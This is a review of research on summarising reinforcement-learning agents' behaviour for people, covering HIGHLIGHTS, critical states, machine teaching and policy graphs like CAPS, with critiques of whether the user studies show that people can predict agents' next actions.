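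Huang and colleagues ran two studies that asked people when they would take control from a policy. In the first, 72 people considered a policy for *Pong*, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. One group read only that the policy won 95% of the time. The other five groups saw constructed sets of critical states, each set with at most one fault. When the examples included a wrong action, people trusted the policy less and were more likely to take control in two of the six test states. When a critical state was missing, trust ratings hardly changed, and people took control only slightly more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost half of the people who had seen the policy handle similar situations correctly would still have taken control at a critical moment.

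The second study used two trained policies for steering a car on a simulated highway. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 steps, but the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. The researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 steps, sorted them into ten clusters of similar states, and used the most critical state from each cluster. Sixty people saw both policies in these ten states, in random states, or in one minute of continuous driving. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also reported more trust in the better policy, but that difference was not significant.

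Taking control makes sense only if you expect a bad move, so this task is closer to prediction than a question about trust is. But Huang and colleagues checked whether people took control more readily from the worse policy, not whether each intervention would have prevented a mistake. People who had seen critical states also intervened less with both policies.

### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose which one should play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

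In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. Odds ratios can make differences in accuracy look larger than they are. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the agent trained for 400 games with the one trained for 2,000.

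The effects were larger in a second experiment with 48 people. The odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which shows more varied clips, did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart. For that pair, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS.

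The opening clips did so badly partly because they misled people. The best agent seemed to take more risks early in the game, and participants wrote that these risks would soon get it killed. In the second experiment, people often rejected the weakest agent because a ghost caught it in one clip. They were right to reject it, but one death in five clips is weak evidence.

Nobody in either experiment had to predict a move, and Amir and Amir mention action prediction only as a possible future measure. The experiments also add to the evidence that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they do. In the first experiment, people did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips for one pair, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers tend to think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

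### Important clips against random ones, with and without saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, came closer to testing people's mental models. They also used neural-network agents, which played the Atari version of *Ms. Pac-Man* from raw pixels. This version has nine actions instead of four, and the original importance score no longer worked well. Two of the three agents were biased against certain actions. An agent that seldom tries an action has a poor estimate of that action's Q-value, so the lowest Q-value in a state could be almost arbitrary. The researchers therefore measured the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values, instead of the highest and lowest.

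Three invented states show how the scores differ:

| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10, 2, −5 | 15 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 10, 9.9, −5 | 15 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

All three scores separate the first state from the second. In the third state, where the agent has two good options and one terrible one, the original score is high and the new one is low. This could be a drawback in the Atari game, where "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect. If both would save the agent and every other action would kill it, the new score might still be close to zero.

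The researchers trained one agent on the normal game score, one with rewards only for energy pills, and one with a large penalty for being caught by a ghost. They divided 134 people into four groups. Two groups saw five random clips of each agent, and the other two saw five clips of each chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps laid over the clips in green.

Participants first watched each agent, described its strategy, and chose up to three objects that were most important to that strategy, such as energy pills, ghosts or cherries. Two of the researchers had written the scoring key in advance, with a point for each right object and a deduction for a wrong one. Participants then compared the agents in pairs and chose the better player, as in the earlier study.

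| Measure | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips with saliency | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for choosing objects, three agents combined | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen (guessing gives 50%) | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |

Selecting important clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people identify what mattered to the agents. The effect size, a rank-biserial correlation, was 0.34 without saliency maps and 0.58 with them. This means a random person who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips would outscore a random person from the other group about 67% of the time without saliency maps and 79% with them, counting ties as half. For choosing the better agent, the effect was 0.30 without saliency maps. With them, it was 0.13 and not statistically significant.

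Saliency maps made no significant difference on any measure. In the most promising result, people who saw the maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, scoring 2.13 against 1.50, but this could have been chance (p = 0.088). Participants mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought that an agent must be good if its attention was spread widely over the screen, when it had not learned what to attend to. The maps also depended very little on which action the agent was choosing, so they could not have helped people much to predict its next move.

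The object question is similar to asking people to identify an agent's goal, so a good score doesn't show that they could predict the agent's moves. The answer key also depended on the researchers' judgement.

### Predicting the next move from clips or from data

Pierson's master's thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, included action prediction. Pierson started with a modified version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV that made video summaries of *Ms. Pac-Man* agents and collected a wide range of data about how the agents interacted with the game. Pierson then turned these data into a second kind of explanation.

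The study's 232 participants each answered questions about two of four agents. One group received the video summary, another received the data-based explanation, and a third received both. Participants predicted each agent's next moves, identified the regions of the maze that mattered to it and the risks it faced, and assessed how capable it was overall.

People answered more questions about the agents and their strategies correctly with the data-based explanations than with the videos, although which explanation helped more depended on the context. Data from many games can reveal where the agent usually goes, while a clip shows only one path through one part of the maze. But the result covers several kinds of question, so it doesn't show that people predicted next moves better. The study also had no comparison group without an explanation. Pierson found that people's stated trust in an assessment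 did not correspond directly to how well they did.

### Clips of two agents disagreeing

Amitai and Amir proposed in *I Don't Think So* (2021) that people comparing two agents should see clips of moments when the agents would act differently, because the agents' most important moments may look alike.

Their algorithm runs one agent, the leader, and checks at every step what the other agent would do in the same state. When the two would choose different actions, the second agent acts on its own for a few steps (five in one environment, ten in another). The algorithm records where it ends up, returns it to the point of disagreement, and continues with the leader. The agents later swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.

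Most disagreements are trivial. For example, two cars may overtake a truck on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks a disagreement higher the more the final states of its two branches differ in value. It calculates a state's value by adding the two agents' estimates, after rescaling them so that neither dominates.

In the first of two experiments, 74 people watched summaries of agents playing *Frogger*, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then hops across a river on logs. The expert agent scored 110,000 on average, and the other two scored 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw disagreements were significantly better at choosing the stronger agent in all three pairs than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled even though the expert scored about twice as much as either of the other agents. Amitai and Amir suspect this was because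 of a single clip in which the expert hopped between logs in a way that looked indecisive.

In the second experiment, 45 people compared pairs of agents driving on a highway and said which one had more of a certain trait. The correct answers came from the agents' reward functions, which favoured speed, distance from other cars, or the right-hand lane. Disagreement clips did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for one of the two pairs, mostly because all five HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent trained to keep its distance happened to show it in the right-hand lane, at the bottom of the screen. The disagreement clips also misrepresented an agent trained to keep clear of the car ahead. It happened to have an empty lane, so it drove fast and seemed less careful about distance than it was.

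The experiments therefore tested whether people could tell agents apart by their skill or priorities, not whether they could predict what either agent would do next. The disagreement videos showed both agents at once, while the HIGHLIGHTS videos showed them separately, so some of the benefit in *Frogger* may have come from the format. Clips of disagreements can also make two agents look more different than they are. If two agents choose the same action in 95% of states, someone who understands one can predict the other most of the time, but a summary made only of disagreements would suggest that they can't.

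### Do decisive moments mislead people about ordinary ones?

One objection to any method that picks out decisive moments is that an agent spends most of its time doing something else. Amir and Amir raised a version of this objection themselves, noting that participants sometimes based their choices on a single event and could not tell from the summary how common such events were.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that 5% of an agent's states are decisive. People who watch decisive clips predict the agent correctly in 90% of those states and in 60% of ordinary ones. People who watch random clips are right in 60% of decisive states and 65% of ordinary ones. Over all states, the scores are

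- decisive clips: 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 60% = 61.5%
- random clips: 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 65% ≈ 64.8%.

Testing people on randomly drawn states would slightly favour random clips, but testing them on decisive states would favour decisive clips by 30 points. Viewers' actual accuracy in ordinary states depends on how they generalise from the clips, which varies between people and tasks.

Huang and colleagues reply that people don't need to know what an agent will do in every state, because in most states the outcome is about the same whatever it does. In the example, if a mistake in predicting a decisive state counts 100 times as much as one in an ordinary state, decisive clips reduce the weighted total of mistakes by more than 60%, even though their viewers make more mistakes. It may also be hard for any summary to improve predictions in ordinary states. When an agent's Q-values for three actions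 are 10, 9.9 and 9.8, its choice may depend on small errors left over from training.

This reply is convincing for someone who must be ready to take over the driving from an agent. It is less convincing for someone who works beside an agent and has to anticipate its routine moves, or who wants to know its habits. A Q-value assumes that the agent returns to its policy after one action, so the score measures how much is lost by a single wrong action. A delivery robot that always takes a slightly slower route may waste hours over a year without ever passing through a state that scores highly.

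A large gap in Q-values doesn't guarantee an important turning point either. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) aimed to show people an agent's actual course alongside what would have happened if it had acted differently. When the researchers chose states by the gap in Q-values, the agents had such a strong incentive to return to their original path that the two courses looked almost identical. The researchers switched to a method based on the value of the last state in each course.

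A more serious problem for safety is that the importance scores come from the agent's own estimates. If a driving policy has not learned that a pedestrian stepping into the road is dangerous, its Q-values there may be nearly equal, which would keep the situation out of the summary. Huang and colleagues expect people to notice the omission and take control when the situation arises. In their *Pong* results, however, a missing critical state had little effect on people, which suggests that this expectation is optimistic. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents, which would help if the agents did not all have the same blind spot.

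Random clips avoid these problems but are less informative. In a 2022 summary of their earlier study, Huber and colleagues called random clips "likelihood-based", because common states are more likely to appear in them. The studies above therefore compared decisive clips with representative ones, and decisive clips did better. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* also uses random clips as the baseline for a version of HIGHLIGHTS with charts of expected rewards. But the tasks in Amir and Amir's study and in Huber's concerned skill and goals, which decisive moments are especially likely to reveal. Neither study tested whether people could predict routine behaviour.

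Some clips also mislead mostly by chance, rather than because the method chose decisive moments. Five clips are a tiny sample of an agent's behaviour, and any method can produce five that happen to show the car in the same lane. Huber and colleagues guarded against this by making ten different random summaries and assigning them to participants at random. When a study uses only one summary for each agent and method, it is hard to tell a bad method from an unlucky set of clips.

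Other researchers have tried adding different kinds of moments. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues against relying only on the largest gaps in Q-values, and notes that earlier user studies mainly measured how proficient people thought an agent was. According to Huber and colleagues, a related 2019 study by Sequeira and colleagues found that summaries based on several criteria helped people identify where an agent spent most of its time and where it needed more training. Clips of decisive moments tend to leave out ordinary behaviour, such as where the agent spends most of its time.

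Viewers can also choose which clips to see. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people used a tool called ASQ-IT to query an agent's behaviour and get clips in response. The researchers compared it with HIGHLIGHTS in a task where people looked for faults in a driving agent, expecting repeated exploration to be useful there. A viewer who sees the car in the right-hand lane five times can ask for clips of it in the other lanes, but first has to suspect that the five clips were unusual.

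## How do people guess what an agent does in situations the summary leaves out?

Readers of a demonstration summary have to generalise from a few examples to the many states the examples don't cover. HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-states method choose examples by how much is at stake in them, regardless of how the reader will generalise. Other researchers assume that readers generalise in a particular way, write that down as an algorithm, and choose the examples from which the algorithm would best predict the agent's behaviour.

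### Copying the agent or inferring what it wants

Researchers have mostly used two models of the reader. Under imitation learning, the reader finds the most similar state in the summary and predicts the action the agent took there, without needing to know what the agent is trying to do. Under inverse reinforcement learning, the reader infers which rewards would explain the examples, then uses planning to predict what an agent with those rewards would do. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and produces behaviour.

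A grid of twelve squares is enough to show the difference. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and always takes a shortest route to one of three coloured tiles. The reader knows this but doesn't know which tile is the agent's goal. The summary gives two examples of what the agent does, shown as arrows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | | | ↓ | red |
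| Middle | → | | blue | ? |
| Bottom | yellow | | | |

The reader has to predict the agent's move from the square with the question mark. An imitator who judges similarity by distance will predict "down", copying the example in the top row because it is two moves away and the other example is three.

A reader who infers rewards uses both examples to work out which tile the agent wants. If the agent wanted the yellow tile, it would have moved down from the middle row, not right. If it wanted the red tile, it would have moved right from the top row, not down. That leaves the blue tile, so the reader predicts that the agent will move left.

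If the agent's goal is in fact the blue tile, the second reader predicts correctly on all nine squares outside the summary, not counting the blue tile itself, where the agent stops. Counting any move along a shortest route as correct, the imitator is right on six and wrong on the square with the question mark and the two squares at the bottom right.

An imitator's predictions depend on which situations they consider similar. Someone who ignores distance might notice that the agent in the top example steps onto an adjacent blue tile. Copying that behavior, they would predict "left", as the other reader does, but without considering the agent's goal.

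### Choosing examples for an assumed reader

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing examples for a learner whose way of learning is known. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) applies it to agents with this objective:

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*) over all sets T of k examples.

Here π\* is the agent's policy, M is the assumed model of the reader, and T is the summary. π̂(T, M) is the policy such a reader would reconstruct from the summary, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

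For an imitator, the selection works as follows.

1. Take every state that is not yet in the summary as a candidate.
2. Add one candidate temporarily, let the model predict the agent's action in all the other states, and count the errors.
3. Do this for every candidate and keep the one that leaves the fewest errors.
4. Repeat until the summary has k examples.

For a reader who infers rewards, researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features. A delivery robot might lose 1 point for every move and 3 points for driving through mud. The reader knows the features but not the weights, w. Each choice the robot makes limits what the weights can be. If it takes action a when it could have taken b, then

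w · (μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0,

where μₐ is the discounted count of each feature that the robot expects to meet after action a, and μ_b is the same for b. For instance, if the robot makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid one patch of mud, the mud must cost at least as much as two moves.

The selection then has four steps, adapted from an algorithm that Brown and Niekum published in 2018.

1. Work out these inequalities for the whole policy.
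2. Drop any that the others already imply.
3. Add the stretch of behaviour that establishes the most inequalities still missing from the summary, and repeat.
4. Stop when the summary is full. If it establishes every inequality before then, fill the remaining space with random stretches.

In the twelve-square grid, no single move rules out both the red and the yellow tile, so a reader who infers rewards needs two examples. The two in the table are as good as any for that reader. An imitator would do better with the arrow in the middle row and an example of the agent moving left from the square with the question mark. The imitator would then predict the agent's move correctly on seven of the nine remaining squares. No pair can do better, because the agent moves in all four directions from the squares around the blue tile, and two examples show at most two of them. This second pair also rules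 out the red and yellow tiles, so it would suit both readers.

### When the summary suits the wrong reader

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, simulated both kinds of reader and gave each one summaries made for the other. In a grid world, a simplified *Pac-Man*, and a simulator of HIV treatment, each reader predicted the agent best from a summary made for it. In the grid world, neither could reconstruct the policy well from the other's summary. In *Pac-Man* and the HIV simulator, the mismatch hurt predictions less with some summaries than with others.

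*Exploring Computational User Models*, a longer paper by the same four researchers, describes a second set of simulations and a study with people. The grid world had 81 tiles in five colours, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points. *Pac-Man* had one ghost and one piece of food with walls on three sides. In the HIV simulator, the agent saw six measurements from a patient and decided whether to use each of two drugs. The summaries contained 12 states for *Pac-Man* and 24 for the others, and the researchers averaged the results over 75 runs.

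When each model of the reader was given a summary made for it, the imitation model predicted more actions correctly in *Pac-Man* and HIV treatment, and the model that infers rewards did better in the grid world. Predictions were usually much worse with a summary made for the other model, but in *Pac-Man* the model that infers rewards did about as well with the summary made for the imitation model as with its own.

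The researchers also measured how well an agent would do by following the reconstructed policy. In one of the mismatched HIV cases, the imitator predicted few actions correctly, yet the policy it reconstructed performed almost as well as the original. Many of its errors must have been in choices that made little difference to the patient.

### What people did with the same summaries

For the human study, the researchers recruited 147 people online and assigned each to one environment and one kind of summary. They left out *Pac-Man*, because people would already have expectations about it, and disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements in the HIV task. Participants passed a quiz on the instructions, practised on three predictions, and then predicted the agent's action in nine states that were not in the summary. The summary stayed on screen throughout. Afterwards, participants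 described how they made their predictions.

The table compares people with the simulated readers on the same nine questions. Random guessing would score 25% in the HIV task and 20% in the grid world.

| Environment and summary | Simulated imitator | Simulated reader who infers rewards | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, made for imitators | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, made for inferring rewards | 33% | 78% | 33% |
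| Grid world, made for imitators | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid world, made for inferring rewards | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for a patient with similar test results. Only one participant described anything like inferring the agent's aims. People did significantly better with the summary made for imitators, as the theory predicts.

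In the grid world, the choice of summary made no significant difference. About 15% of people described imitation, and 27% described inferring the agent's goal, such as reaching blue squares. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. The 20 people who described inferring goals predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation.

That gap doesn't prove that inferring goals is the better strategy, because people wrote their descriptions after making their predictions. Someone who had noticed the agent's goal could describe it, while someone who had noticed nothing might say that they compared colours. The researchers suspect that familiarity explains the difference between the tasks. Most people can work out how to reach a blue square, but not how to treat an unfamiliar disease with unnamed drugs, even if they know the agent's goal.

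Another possible explanation for the HIV result is that the summary made for imitators had more varied examples. It showed 12 separate cases, while the other showed four runs of three consecutive steps, and consecutive measurements of one patient probably resemble each other. The researchers also used only one summary of each kind, and picked the summaries and test states so that the simulated readers differed clearly. The study therefore tests whether a large mismatch in simulation carries over to people, not how often such a mismatch would arise.

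### Showing people what they don't expect

Later researchers mostly assume that people infer rewards, and try to model what a person believes at each point in the summary. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses the delivery robot that loses 3 points for mud and 1 for each move. The summary first shows the robot taking the two-move detour round the mud. From this a person learns that the robot loses points for mud, but not how many.

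Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person initially thinks the robot would make up to some number of extra moves to avoid mud, and that any number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. When avoiding the mud would take four extra moves, the robot drives through it, which is consistent with 40% of those values. The first demonstration rules out every value below 2, so only the values between 2 and 4, or 25% of those that remain, now imply the direct route. The demonstration was accurate and informative, but it made the person more likely to be wrong about the longer detour. A second demonstration, in which the robot drives through the mud, corrects this.

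Standard inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss the value of that second example because it compares the robot's route only with alternatives in which the robot makes one different move and then returns to its usual policy. A person is more likely to imagine the robot going all the way round. Lee and colleagues therefore sample weights a person might currently believe, plan the route each implies, and show the demonstration that rules out the largest share of those weights.

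They tested the method on 216 people recruited online and excluded four as outliers. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three small environments, then drew the robot's whole route in six new layouts per environment. A route counted as correct only if it was optimal. The comparison groups saw demonstrations chosen by the standard alternative methods.

The new method had no significant effect overall. People did worse with it on easy layouts (83% right, compared with 90%) and better on hard ones (44%, compared with 37%). They also rated it as taking more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

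*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds tests between demonstrations to help find out whether a demonstration was too big a step. The program keeps a set of guesses about the weights the person has in mind. After each demonstration, it treats guesses that conflict with the demonstration as less likely. After a wrong answer, it shifts its guesses towards beliefs that would explain the error, shows the correct route, and gives another demonstration and test on the same point.

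In a study with people, this teaching loop reduced the regret of their answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is how much less reward the robot would get by taking the route the person drew instead of the best route. For example, if the four-move detour loses 4 points and driving through the mud loses 3, drawing the detour has a regret of 1. Lower regret can mean that people gave more correct answers or only that their mistakes were smaller. The reduction also reflects the whole loop, including practice and corrections, which could help people even if the program modeled their beliefs poorly.

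*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a student project that Admoni co-supervised, extended a similar loop with demonstrations of wrong behaviour, which people had to correct. The findings suggest that correcting these errors and explaining their reasoning helped people remember the policy over time. Narayan also sorted participants by how they reasoned, and those whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning predicted the robots best. This agrees with the 2019 grid world result, but participants weren't assigned a way of reasoning in either study, so both are weak evidence of cause.

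### Fitting the summary to one person

Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) proposed Personalized Policy Summarization (*PPS*), a method that does not require the user to infer rewards. It starts with a list of candidate policies, one of which is the robot's. It asks the user what the robot will do in selected states to estimate how strongly they believe that each policy is the robot's. It then picks the examples that should do most to raise the user's belief in the correct policy.

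The method allows for the possibility that a user misunderstands an example. If p is the probability that they understand it, their new belief is

p × (belief after understanding the example) + (1 − p) × (previous belief).

Suppose someone gives the correct policy a probability of 50%, and an example would raise this to 75% if they understood it. With p = 0.5, the program would estimate their new belief at 62.5%. The program starts with p at 0.5 and then sets it to the share of questions the user has answered correctly.

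With simulated users, the program formed a reasonable estimate of their beliefs after about three quizzes of four questions. It did less well with 33 online participants, who had been told what the robot was trying to do. In a rescue task with 24 candidate policies, it identified the policy they had been told about for 12 people and a very similar one for another 7. In a navigation task with 32 candidates, it identified the correct policy for 2 people and a very similar one for another 12. Some of the errors may be due to the participants, who answered only about half of the navigation questions in line with what they had been told.

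The main experiment had 30 students, half of whom received personalised examples. Everyone first learned one policy, then heard that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour, and saw six examples of the new policy. Both groups answered the same kinds of quiz, but the program used the answers to choose examples only for the personalised group. On questions about the robot's objectives and their order, that group scored 86% against the other group's 71% in the navigation task, and 88% against 77% in the rescue task.

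The personalised group also scored higher on questions about the robot's next action and how to work alongside it, but Qian and colleagues describe only the improvement on objectives as significant. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in action prediction. The evidence so far is that personalised examples help people learn what a robot is trying to do, but it is much less certain that they help people predict its next move.

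To choose examples that correct a user's belief about an agent, a program needs a list of candidate policies that includes something close to that belief. In the 2019 grid world, some people thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it responded only to the colours of tiles. If all of a program's candidates were about colours, it could not represent that belief and would probably choose examples to correct a different one.

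Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein avoid a fixed list in a short paper for a workshop on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) edited the proceedings, *ToM4AI 2025*. The method uses Bayesian inference over a continuous range of possible rewards, and draws samples from what a reader would believe after the examples so far. It then scores each action by

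P(action | true reward) ÷ average P(action | sampled reward).

If the true reward gives an action a probability of 0.9 and the samples give it 0.3 on average, the score is 3, and the reader would learn a lot from seeing the action. If both probabilities are 0.9, the score is 1. The method plans a whole sequence of actions with high scores, so it may include an uninformative step to reach an informative one. The researchers demonstrated it on a small grid with three goals, where the simulated reader's beliefs ended up closer to the true rewards. They have not tested it on people, and they leave a comparison with existing machine teaching methods to future work.

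### Do people reason like these algorithms?

The experiments support the idea that people sometimes copy the examples and sometimes infer the agent's goals, but people don't closely follow the algorithm for either. In the 2019 grid world, the simulated reader that inferred rewards scored 100% with the right summary and 22% with the wrong one. People who described inferring goals did about equally well with both. They may have used common sense to fill in what the examples left open, such as by assuming that an agent has one favourite colour.

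The 2022 delivery robot experiment provides similar evidence. Each group's full set of demonstrations narrowed the possible weights by the same amount, so a reader who applied inverse reinforcement learning perfectly would have learned equally much from any of them. But people's scores on easy and hard layouts depended on which set they saw, so the order and size of the steps do affect what people learn.

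The approach did better at predicting which questions people would find hard. Lee and colleagues considered the weights a person might plausibly believe the robot had, and rated each layout by how many of them would lead to the robot's actual route. People got 86% of the easiest layouts right, 71% of the middle group and 40% of the hardest, and they were less confident about the harder ones. Hard layouts may also have been difficult for other reasons, such as needing more planning. Even so, a rough model of what the reader believes could help a developer find the states where people are likely to mispredict an agent, and add examples of those states to the summary.

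These experiments also made inferring rewards easier than it often is in practice. Lee and colleagues told participants which features affected the robot's reward, so participants only had to work out how much each one mattered. Someone watching an unfamiliar agent would first have to guess which things on screen it responds to.

Inferring rewards is also risky when the agent is faulty, because the reader assumes that the agent is reasonably good at achieving its goal. Suppose the agent in the twelve-square grid has the blue tile as its goal but has learned to go down from the square with the question mark. The reader who worked out the goal now predicts the wrong move, and the imitator is right by luck. Adding the faulty move to the summary might not help much, since a reader who assumes competence could conclude that the agent has a different goal. Some versions of inverse reinforcement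 learning allow for random mistakes, but this agent would make the same mistake every time it reached that square.

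## Can people predict actions from diagrams and rules that simplify a policy?

A diagram or a set of rules shows readers the pattern in an agent's behaviour, which they would have to work out for themselves from clips. It can also cover far more states than five clips because it treats many different states as the same. Readers will therefore mispredict the agent wherever it acts differently in states that the summary has merged.

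### The origin of policy graphs

In a policy graph, each node is a group of similar states. The arrows show what the agent does in those states and which group it is likely to reach next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced these diagrams under the name "abstract policy graphs" and gave an algorithm that builds them from an agent's recorded steps.

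The algorithm first sorts the recorded states by the action the agent takes in them. Within each group, it then looks for the yes-or-no feature that makes the most difference to the reward the agent can expect. The importance of a feature is

(v₀ − v₁) × √(p₀p₁),

where v₀ and v₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group that those states make up. If the size of this number is above a threshold, the algorithm splits the group by that feature. It keeps splitting until no feature in any group matters enough, then counts how often the agent moved from each group to every other.

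In the corridor with the key and the door, sorting the states by action is enough to separate those without the key from those with it.

Topin and Veloso tested their graphs on a simulated production task in which an agent has to make some items before it can make others. One node covered all the states where the agent had items 2 and 3. In those states, the agent made item 1, which requires both. The graphs grew far more slowly than the number of states, which the researchers increased from 32 to more than a billion.

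When actions had predictable results, the graphs also predicted the agent's later actions correctly. When chance affected the results, accuracy fell gradually for actions further in the future. In the graphs, the agent's next node depends only on its current node, although in practice it may depend on which of the node's states the agent is in. Topin and Veloso measured the accuracy of the graphs, not of people using them.

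### How CAPS builds a graph

In Topin and Veloso's diagrams, each node showed only an identifying number and an action, so a reader could not see which situations it covered. In *CAPS* (short for Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that labels the nodes in words. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), mostly the same team, extended the method in a journal paper, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*.

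The main example is *Mountain Car*, a standard exercise in which a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. The car can't climb the hill directly, so it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. At each step it accelerates left, accelerates right or coasts. CAPS summarises a policy for this task in five steps.

1. Collect descriptions and data. A user writes short statements that can be true or false of a state, such as "On the left slope" or "Moving right slowly". The program records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, including each state's value and how random the agent's choice of action was.
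2. Group the states. A clustering algorithm scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. The tree divides the states into regions by asking questions such as whether the car's speed is above a certain number, and the regions with many real points become the groups. Cutting the tree off at a higher level merges groups and produces a smaller graph.
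3. Mark the critical groups. The program averages the entropy of the agent's choices in each group, as in the critical-states method, and highlights the 10% of groups with the lowest averages.
4. Draw the arrows. For each group, the program counts how often the agent took each action and which group came next, and turns the counts into probabilities.
5. Label the nodes. A statement goes into a node's label if it is true in more than a set share of the node's states. The program joins statements with "and" if they tend to be true together, and with "or" if they don't or can't be.

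In the finished *Mountain Car* graph, the agent alternates between its three actions at the bottom of the valley. When the car is high on the left slope and moving slowly left, the agent always coasts. A newcomer would probably not expect the agent to coast there, since the flag is on the right and the car is still moving away from it.

Five hundred steps are a small sample, though. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of involving a rare situation, there is about a 61% chance that the situation never appears in the data. The graph would then omit it, and a reader might assume the nearest node applied.

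The labels can also hide a distinction that the graph contains. Suppose CAPS correctly separates "square 3 without the key" from "square 3 with the key", but the user has written statements only about position. The graph will have two nodes labelled "on square 3", one with an arrow to the left and one with an arrow to the right, and a reader won't know which to use. The graph would still score 100% on fidelity, because the program adds the labels after it has formed the groups. Liu and colleagues present this order as an advantage, because badly chosen statements can't spoil the grouping.

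Even a complete set of statements can produce vague labels. In a task where a cart balances a pole, one label describes the cart as moving left or right and being on the left or in the middle. The 2017 method by Hayes and Shah includes a statement only if it is true in every state of a group, and it produced no label for the same group. CAPS produces a label more often because it accepts statements that are false in some of the states.

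### A graph that is readable and wrong

CAPS chooses how far to simplify by picking the level of the tree with the lowest total of

value error + average action entropy + α × number of nodes.

The value error measures how badly the arrows predict future reward. For each node, it is the squared difference between the average value of its states and the value implied by the nodes that come next. The action entropy is low if the agent nearly always takes the same action within a node. Both tend to fall as the graph grows, while the last term rises. The number α sets how much accuracy CAPS can lose to remove one node.

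The corridor shows what can go wrong when a graph merges all the states that share a square, whether or not the agent has the key. The table shows the agent's seven moves on one journey from square 3 and the resulting nodes.

| Square | Without the key | With the key | Merged node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | right | right |
| 2 | left | right | left 50%, right 50% |
| 3 | left | right | left 50%, right 50% |
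| 4 | | right | right |
| 5 | | right | right |

The merged graph has five nodes instead of seven and is easy to follow, but it wrongly shows the agent choosing at random on squares 2 and 3. Someone who predicts the most common action in each node, however they break ties, gets five of the seven moves correct, which is no better than answering "right" every time.

Predictions of the whole route are even worse. According to the arrows, an agent on square 3 has a ⅔ probability of reaching the goal without visiting square 1. The real agent never does this, because it can't open the door without the key. To calculate the ⅔, let x be this probability. The agent either goes right immediately, with probability ½, or goes left and comes straight back to square 3, with probability ¼, and then has probability x again. So x = ½ + ¼x, which gives x = ⅔.

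Whether CAPS would choose this graph depends on α. The nodes for squares 2 and 3 have an entropy of 1 bit each and the other three have none, so the average entropy is 0.4 bits. If the graph keeps all seven states separate, the average is 0. Ignoring the value error, the formula gives the wrong graph a better score whenever α is greater than 0.2, because the benefit of removing two nodes then outweighs the added entropy.

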